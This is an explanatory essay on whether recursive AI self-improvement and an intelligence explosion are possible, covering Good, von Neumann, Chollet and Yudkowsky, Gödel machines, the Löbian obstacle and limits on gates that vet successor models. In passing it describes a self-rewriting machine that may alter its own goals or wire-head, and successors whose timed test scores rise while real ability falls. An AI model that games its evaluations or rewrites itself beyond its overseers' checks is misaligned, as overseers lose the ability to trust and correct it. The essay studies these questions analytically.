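# Is Recursive Self-Improvement Possible, and How Does the Answer Shape a Singularity?

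## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "singularity" mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which is in turn better at building successors. Capability means how well a system performs across intellectual tasks, including designing AI. If many rounds followed one another quickly, they would produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability far beyond the human level. People often call that event "the singularity", though the word has other meanings.

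The classic statement of the idea comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, and his argument fits into one paragraph:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
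4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Few critics dispute the first two steps, which are a definition and a plain observation. The argument depends on the move from the third step to the fourth. Good wrote that the fourth would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue that the better machines could design better ones again, that each gain would be as large as the last, or that the gains would come quickly.

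An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is more concrete about the mechanism. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a baby, then the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the century ended. Both dates have passed without such a machine, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would follow if one existed. Good also conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

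### Improving, and improving at improving

A program can get better at a task without getting better at making improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better". By this account, a system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory for a computer does not.

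A survey from November 2026 gives the distinction a formula. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is the thing being improved at round k, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it did, and Iₖ is the improver, meaning whatever proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. In ordinary improvement, X might be a draft, a chess program or a whole AI model, while the improver stays the same from round to round. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver also improves. A system with a fixed improver therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if it produces ever stronger models for years.

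Much automated research is not yet recursive. AI agents now write faster code for training models and running chips, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that the research process producing this code has not become more efficient.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a borderline case. As its neural network improved, its search found better moves, and the resulting games trained the network further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites AlphaZero to illustrate recursive improvement through data. But AlphaZero does not meet the stricter definition, which requires a successor that is better at building successors, because its training method never changed and it learned nothing about designing AI.

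*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are often conflated: that AI can help with AI research, that better AI makes this help more valuable and so reinforces itself, and that the research could become autonomous enough to sustain its own improvement. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. For example, an engineer who uses AI to finish a program in half the time may still wait just as long for scarce chips to test it on.

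### Seed AI and the trouble with "self"

Many people picture recursive self-improvement as a program rewriting its own code. Much of that picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who coined the term "seed AI". In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a version that starts with minimal intelligence and improves over many rounds.

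Real AI development doesn't work this way. A laboratory consists of researchers, several models, code, data and chips, and none of these rewrites itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) therefore asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. The question matters partly because where we draw the line around a system affects what we think it can do. An improvement loop also needs a signal of what counts as better, and Salvaggio argues that a model cannot yet generate equally good signals for every layer of its own architecture. Without outside correction, the loop would then keep amplifying its own output, like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

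A fairly easy answer to the boundary problem is to use "self" in a purely structural sense, as Genewein and colleagues do, to mean that the process applies to itself. Good remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. Yampolskiy notes that successive rounds of improvement might replace most of the original source code, so the system is really trying to create a different, smarter system.

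Good's argument requires a chain of successors. Model A does some of the work that produces model B, and B, being better at that work, contributes more to model C. People may be involved at every step, and nothing needs to persist from the first model to the last. Engineers once used lathes to cut the parts for more accurate lathes, though no lathe improved itself.

Salvaggio's point about judgement still applies, because a chain of successors needs some way to distinguish better versions from worse ones, just as a single self-rewriting program does.

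### How developers make a model

Seed AI also differs from current systems in where its abilities are stored. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People write the program that trains the network, but training sets the weights, which hold most of the model's abilities. Building a successor therefore usually means running the training again with something changed.

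Training starts with pretraining, in which the network reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Post-training then makes this predictor useful. Developers show it good answers to imitate and set it problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check. When an attempt succeeds, the training program adjusts the weights to make similar text more likely. Salvaggio credits training on these checkable problems with many of the recent gains in both fields.

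All of this takes compute, the chips and running time for training models, operating them and testing ideas. It also takes algorithms, and better ones get more capability from the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year over the past decade, better hardware has multiplied compute per dollar by about 1.5, rising investment has multiplied spending by 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The combined growth in "effective compute" is 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. They stress that each factor is uncertain.

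Developers also need evaluation, the tests that show whether a new version is better than the old one. Around the finished model they build a scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. This program gives the model tools, memory and instructions without changing the model itself. An AI system could in principle take over work on any of these parts, but some gains would take much longer to arrive than others.

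| Part | What an AI system might contribute | When the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Better instructions, tools and memory for itself | At once |
| Evaluation | Harder tests, more reliable grading | At the next comparison of versions |
| Data | Worked solutions and simulated tasks for training | After the next training run |
| Algorithms | New network designs and training methods | After the next training run |
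| Compute | New chip designs, and eventually new chip factories | After manufacture or construction |

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* groups the same possibilities into three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. Genewein and colleagues add a route that the table leaves out. A group of AI systems might divide its work among specialists and use the resources this saves to form a larger, more specialised group. The researchers consider it unclear whether this will matter much, since today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

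Researchers have begun to sort the fast-growing literature along similar lines. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and classifies systems by what they improve and who validates the change. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may guide the changes while people audit the results, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review.

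Liu and colleagues similarly ask what can improve and where the feedback comes from. Their answers to the first question range from a single output, through the model, the scaffold and the training environment, to the improver. The feedback may come from people, from the environment (for instance, whether a program runs or crashes), from another AI acting as judge, or from a feedback mechanism that itself changes with experience.

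Nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed is what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and eventually levels off. Very few papers describe a system that also rewrites the standard. The survey covers only published research, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish.

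### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than the debate about AI. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, cites the remark and adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

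In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools. The first, accelerating change, is associated with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. In its strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions will arrive. The second school, the event horizon, is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. It holds that once minds greater than human exist, people can no longer foresee what will happen, or in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded". The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which minds use their intelligence to improve the source of intelligence.

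The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 is making the kind of forecast that Vinge's horizon rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

They also rest on different assumptions. Kurzweil's acceleration does not require any AI to design another. Vinge's horizon requires minds more intelligent than humans, but in his account these might come from computer networks, links between brains and machines, or biology. In its broad sense, a singularity is a period of technological change so fast or so deep that it transforms human affairs beyond ordinary prediction. An intelligence explosion is one proposed cause.

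Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Some growth equations reach infinity at a finite date. This behaviour is best called singular growth, to distinguish it from the historical event. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use "the Singularity" even for rapid growth that has no such point.

### Four claims inside one question

To ask whether recursive self-improvement is possible is to ask several things at once. From weakest to strongest, they are:

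1. An agent can design another agent more capable than itself.
2. The successor can do the same, and so can its successor.
3. The gains do not shrink away as the rounds go on.
4. The rounds come quickly.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails, and the later sections take them in turn.

The second does not follow from the first, because an agent might build an improved successor that cannot make any further improvement. Similarly, J. Storrs Hall (2007) argues in *Self-Improving AI* that if people can build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the AI could go on improving without limit.

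Self-improvement can also continue forever and yield only a small total gain. Suppose a system's capability is 100 on some scale, the first round adds 10, and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The rounds never stop, yet capability never reaches 120. Yampolskiy gives the example of a speed-optimising program applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain would be zero. For AI research, the third claim depends on whether each advance helps the next round of research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls that threshold "recursive criticality" and defines it by the balance between the two effects rather than by any particular level of intelligence.

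Even if the gains hold up, the speed of improvement depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. If every round raises capability by 10 per cent, capability doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes less than two months if each round lasts a week, but more than seventy years if each round has to wait ten years for a new kind of chip factory. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and that manufacturing cannot speed up without limit.

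## Can an agent design something more capable than itself?

The first of the four claims requires only that an agent can design something more capable than itself once, but many people doubt even this. They feel that makers can put into a machine only what they already have, so the machine could at best equal its maker.

Some critics compare recursive self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an internet forum post, replies that perpetual motion is impossible because it breaks the laws of thermodynamics, and asks whether any similar proof rules out self-improvement. No known law conserves capability the way physics conserves energy. Someone who cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head can build a calculator that does it instantly. The comparison holds only in a weaker form, because an improving system needs compute and experience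 and will stall if they run out.

The classic statement of this doubt comes from Ada Lovelace's 1840s notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) gave several answers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, including that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine can think for itself, then Babbage's could too, even if Lovelace had no reason to think so at the time.

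Turing also argued that people who give an order do not necessarily know everything that follows from it, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume they do. He had put a short program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

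Modern training supports his view, because no engineer chooses an AI system's weights. Lovelace's remark is still literally true, since the system does what its programmers ordered, but that doesn't limit how good the system can become.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann gave a more exact version of the puzzle in lectures in Illinois in December 1949. He described two seemingly obvious observations that contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete description of it and assembly instructions, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But today's plants and animals descend from far simpler organisms. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks, so his puzzle is close to the question about capability.

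To resolve it, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of a dozen or so kinds, such as girders, switches and muscles. It has three units:

- A, the constructor, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates a description.
- C, the controller, runs the other two in turn, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and sets it free.

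The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Write φ(X) for the tape that describes machine X. When the three units receive φ(X), they produce X with its own copy of φ(X) attached. If the tape describes the three units themselves, the machine reproduces:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

A complete plan of the machine would seem to need to contain a copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided this regress by using the tape twice. The constructor reads it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself.

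If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any further device, a parent without D will build offspring that have D and pass it on. Random changes to the tape act like mutations. A change in the description of A, B or C will leave the next generation sterile, while a change in the description of D gives later generations a modified D.

Von Neumann concluded from this that complexity has a critical size below which machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. A machine above that size can make others that are more complex and have "higher potentialities" than itself, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that this threshold was in the millions of parts.

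Anyone can check von Neumann's self-copying design step by step, but the threshold is much less secure. He said that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it, and that the idea would stay vague until someone defined it properly. In a later manuscript, he listed whether machines can progress to more efficient types as a separate question, which he thought still needed to be formulated more clearly.

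Von Neumann's construction also does not explain where an improved design comes from. He showed that a machine can build and pass on abilities that its own body lacks, but he accepted that a description of X is as complex as X, so someone or something has to write the better tape. Software makes copying and building easy, since any computer can duplicate a program and run it, but the designer still has to find a better program.

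Turing made a similar comparison in 1950, between minds and piles of uranium. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one new idea, while a few are "supercritical" and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but acknowledged that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

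### Generate, test and keep the best

A designer can find a better design without working it out in advance, by generating many variants, testing them, keeping the best and varying those again. An editor's introduction to Ashby (1956), an article by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, explains why this could make a machine more capable than its designer. Producing possible answers is easy, but selecting the right one is hard. If intelligence is mostly selection, a program that selects better than its author is also more intelligent.

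Turing proposed making AI in much this way. He wanted to build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Such insight reduces the number of trials needed, but the method can work with very little of it.

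To design something more capable than itself, an agent needs a test that still works on things better than the agent. A coach with a stopwatch can pick the fastest of a hundred runners without being able to keep up with any of them, but a coach who judges by running style might reject the fastest runner because the style is unfamiliar. Games and mathematics have tests that work like the stopwatch. The rules of chess determine who won, however well the players play, and a computer can check every line of a proof that no person could have found. It is harder to judge which of two research plans is wiser.

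A simple model shows how much a poor test costs. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, the test scores do too, and the designer keeps the candidate with the highest score. The average gain in true quality is then

gain = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is how far the best of n candidates typically stands above the average, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between score and true quality.

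| Candidates tested | Gain with a perfect test (ρ = 1) | Gain with a poor test (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 |

With the poor test, the designer has to try ten thousand candidates to gain as much as it would from ten with a perfect test. If the scores are unrelated to quality, trying more candidates doesn't help.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. If a designer always tests programs on the same fifty questions, a program that merely stores the fifty answers gets full marks, and the designer is more likely to find such a program by searching more widely. Over many rounds, the scores could keep rising while real ability stayed the same or fell.

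A deeper objection comes from a commenter in the forum discussion *Would Marilyn vos Savant be proportionally more likely to destroy the world*. An AI would have to estimate the value of improving its own intelligence, and the commenter doubts that any intelligence can do this for a whole level above its own, where a level is something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans. This is a good objection to planning the whole leap in advance, because a designer may be unable to estimate what a far better design would be worth or how many trials to run. But a designer using generate-and-test can take small steps and measure the result of each, without having to foresee the next level.

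The same difficulty arises in testing how well a system designs AI. To find out which of two systems is the better designer, a tester has to let both design something and compare the results. If the results are themselves meant to be designers, comparing them takes another round of design. Short research exercises would be quicker, but their scores might correlate poorly with success at real research.

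### What evolution and game-playing programs prove

Evolution works by generate-and-test. Mutation and recombination produced variants, survival and reproduction tested them, and this process, which had no foresight, eventually produced people. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* calls this "a kind of weak existence argument", and adds that an algorithm aimed at the task should do it more efficiently than a blind process.

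The argument is weak partly because evolution is not an agent, so it makes little sense to say that humans are more capable than their designer. Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and no laboratory can run that many trials. Nor did evolution need anyone to design a test, whereas human designers have to invent a test of intelligence and may get it wrong. Evolution does show that general intelligence can come from a process that has none.

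Programs that play games supply the missing agent. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (February 1950) suggested that a chess-playing computer might defeat the person who designed its program. Such victories have long been routine. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go. The original AlphaGo had started from a large store of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, used a simpler design and was far better than any human player after three days of playing against itself.

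So people can build something that surpasses them at a demanding intellectual skill, even if they lack the skill themselves. But Go has exact rules and an automatic test, and AlphaGo Zero could not design programs.

Neither example shows a general designer producing a better general designer, as Good's argument requires. Evolution produced general designers but is not one itself, and DeepMind's researchers are general designers but produced a Go player. The two cases do refute the principle that a product can never surpass its source, so anyone who still rejects the first claim has to explain why the ability to design intelligence is different.

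### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, offered such an explanation in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from "a profound misunderstanding" of both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky published a reply nine days later that quotes the essay and answers it passage by passage.

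Chollet starts from the claim that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He thinks a human brain is specialised for being human and would probably fail in the body of an octopus.

Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of all possible problems. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

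(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails this comes to about two-thirds. The rule soon matches any fixed bias, and with a fair coin it does almost as well as always guessing 50 per cent. A person is more general still, because they can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where the rule would only estimate that a third of the tosses are heads. Some predictors are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns to find, and the theorem does not prevent a machine from being more general than a person. Chollet also pointed out that the AI systems of 2017 were narrow, but a single language model now writes programs, translates and solves mathematical problems.

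Chollet next asks why people with exceptionally high IQs have not taken over the world, if intelligence is so powerful. Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ so little that we can infer little from them about what other designs could do, just as we could infer little about human abilities from the cleverest chimpanzee. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, nor could it have contained complex new machinery. If an adaptation needs ten genetic parts and each occurs in half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts.

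Chollet argues that no individual has ever built a mind greater than their own, and that doing so takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated science. He concludes that a future AI will be no more able to design its superior than any one of us is. If an individual could do it, he reasons, somebody would already have managed it over "billions of trials", meaning human lives. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this reasoning would show that no unsolved problem can ever be solved. Besides, hardly any of those billions of people tried to build an AI, and most lived before there were computers.

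Yudkowsky argues that a single agent can get much further than a civilisation that has worked hard on the same problem. Human players had studied Go for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days. He adds that in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because thousands of people cannot usefully divide up a single chess move the way scientists can divide up a research programme.

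Part of Chollet's argument still holds. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual people, but people design AI together. A machine slightly better than the best AI researcher might add little to the work of thousands of researchers who already have good tools. To design a better successor without help, it would have to match the whole community. But an AI need not work alone, so Chollet's conclusion does not follow. If one copy can do a researcher's job, a data centre running ten thousand copies starts to resemble a research community.

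Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Better factory robots help make better factory robots, and science builds tools that speed up science, but he holds that such systems usually improve linearly or level off. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says this is because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

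Linear progress is not a general law. As Yudkowsky points out in his MIRI reply, world economic output has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Science is harder to judge because the answer depends on how one measures a discovery. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, but he blames bureaucracy, without offering evidence, and does not expect a single unified agent to suffer from it.

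He also accepts that bottlenecks exist. He guesses that chips a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five, and that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up only fiftyfold. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much bottlenecks slow progress. In the interview, Chollet says that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing".

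## Do logic, computability or physics forbid an endless chain?

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* collects more than a dozen theorems and laws of nature that critics have suggested might stop a chain of ever more capable successors. He wrote that recursively self-improving software had not been proven possible, and he expected the debate to last until someone either found an insurmountable obstacle or built a working example.

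An obstacle might prevent the chain from starting, force it to end somewhere, or end it near the human level. These possibilities are easy to confuse. For example, a proof that no machine can be infinitely intelligent would not rule out machines far more intelligent than any person.

### The Gödel machine and the shortage of proofs

The most exact design for a program that improves itself comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist. The program that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. It works as follows:

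1. The designers supply an ordinary problem solver and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well the machine's future goes.
2. They write axioms that describe the hardware, the possible behaviour of the environment, the utility function and the machine's own starting code.
3. While the problem solver works, a proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof.
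4. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
5. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The machine switches to new code only if switching now beats waiting. The search continues while it waits, so the value of waiting includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", though only relative to the machine's axioms and searcher at the time. The machine may even change its utility function, provided that the old function rates the change as an improvement. A rewrite doesn't always make the machine cleverer. If the highest reward comes from pressing a lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to press faster.

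The design shows that a program can, without contradiction, rewrite all of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. But useful proofs are scarce. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some good rewrites therefore have no proof, and the machine cannot make them.

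Time is a more practical problem. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proved that this slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, so theorists count the method as optimal. But a machine with a limited lifetime still has to wait for a proof. It could rewrite its searcher to run faster, but the original slow searcher has to find the first proof.

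The axioms are just as hard to supply. Schmidhuber points out that it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile. But to prove that a new network design will make a language model better at science, the machine would need axioms about language, science and the training data that nobody knows how to write.

AI researchers hardly ever prove that a new training method is better. They try it and measure the result, and later programs named after the Gödel machine do the same. This history suggests that people can make good use of improvements without proof. Schmidhuber thinks people could not do much with unprovable improvements, so he is not worried that the Gödel machine would miss them.

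### Why a cautious agent cannot vouch for its twin

A machine that requires proof has another difficulty when it builds a successor that also reasons by proof. It needs a way to trust that successor, and the ones after it, to keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 technical report on "tiling agents". LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that an agent tiles when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

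Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same system T but runs faster. A cannot check each of B's future actions in advance, and if it could, it would have little need of B. So it requires a general argument:

1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
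3. Therefore every action B takes is safe.

A can establish the first line by reading B's code. The second line is the trouble, because A also reasons in T, and T cannot prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem makes this precise. For any statement S,

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

T can prove that "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents A from completing the argument even if B is perfectly safe.

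A can get around this by giving B a weaker system that T can prove reliable. But B must then give its own successor an even weaker system. If the first agent starts with a hundred layers of trust, the hundredth successor has none left to pass on. A proposal called parametric polymorphism leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so that parent and child can use the same formal system. In the forum discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a commenter explains that such an agent "can always tile" and never discovers that the layers have run out, though the method still has a drawback.

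Another way around Löb's theorem is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines trusting another agent as not wanting to modify it when given the chance. Its first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour.

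Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. Their second theorem is more realistic because the agent makes its decisions one at a time, but the proof assumes that these decisions do not interfere with one another, which the researchers call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their results also concern agents that leave themselves unchanged, and trusting an unchanged self is easier than trusting a successor that thinks better.

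Developers use the simplest solution, which is to test the successor. Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle completely, but small risks add up over a long chain. If every new version has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious fault that the tests miss, a chain of a hundred versions has only about a 37 per cent chance of having no such faults. Yampolskiy worries that harmless-looking bugs could build up like mutations until they damage the system's ability to judge its successors. However, a more capable successor might find and repair its predecessors' mistakes.

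An agent can also trust its later self too much. In the procrastination paradox, an agent sees that an improvement will be just as good tomorrow, so it puts the improvement off forever. This happens only if waiting does no harm. A Gödel machine's utility function can penalize delay, and a company with competitors has reasons to hurry.

The Löbian obstacle stops only an agent that requires a particular form of certainty. A careless agent can build a more capable successor without proof that the successor shares its goals, so the obstacle, if anything, makes safe improvement harder than improvement alone.

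### No perfect judge of improvements

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to undermine testing. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property. Being very intelligent is presumably such a property, so Yampolskiy lists the theorem as an obstacle to any system that searches through arbitrary programs for a better one.

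In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an improvement loop. They consider a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. An ideal gate would accept every improvement and reject every other change. They prove that no gate can do both for all possible programs.

The proof uses a very simple measure of success. A program scores 1 if it prints "1", and otherwise 0. The current program prints "0". Now imagine a candidate that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

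- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints "0", so the gate has accepted something that is no better.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate prints "1", so the gate has turned down a real improvement.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Letting the gate choose randomly doesn't avoid the problem, since Moser and colleagues proved that no such gate can exist, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate. Their theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, although people make mistakes too. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

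Real tests have time limits, which defeat this trick. If the gate runs every candidate for up to an hour, the gate takes more than an hour to run, so a candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself cannot finish in time and scores nothing. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can try them all and find an improvement whenever the list contains one. The improvement is guaranteed only on the timed test, which may not measure what the designers wanted.

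Moser and colleagues give an example in which the timed score rises in every round while real ability falls. With ten tasks, it runs like this:

| Round | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. This loss gets past the gate without any deception by the candidates. The researchers suggest occasionally running the tests with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

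An improvement loop doesn't need a perfect test for which changes to accept. The Gödel machine accepts only changes with a valid proof, so it never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues show that a loop with this kind of test must miss infinitely many good changes, but it could still find infinitely many others. They state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses similar mathematics to argue that an agent cannot certify its own generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Majumdar argues that the term has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how common each one is, what counts as success and how many resources the agent may use. A tiny change in the mix of tasks can then make an agent that met the definition fail it.

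Once the definition of generality is fixed, whether an agent meets it depends on what the agent does. By Rice's theorem, no program, including an agent examining itself, can then give the right answer for every agent. Majumdar concludes that any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on certifying generality is "ill-posed", but few plans do. To continue a chain, a developer has to find out whether the new version is better than the old one at the work that matters. A finite set of tests can give good evidence of that without settling whether either version is general.

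### Mahoney's bound on complexity

A different objection is that a closed program cannot create new information. A 2008 mailing-list post by the programmer Matt Mahoney, *Is there a model for RSI?*, lists this argument against recursive self-improvement, stating that no program can output one of greater algorithmic complexity. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the standard definition of algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list.

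Taken literally, the claim is false. Peter de Blanc (2008) replied on the same mailing list with the counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in its memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first or simpler, so some machine in the line must have built one more complex than itself.

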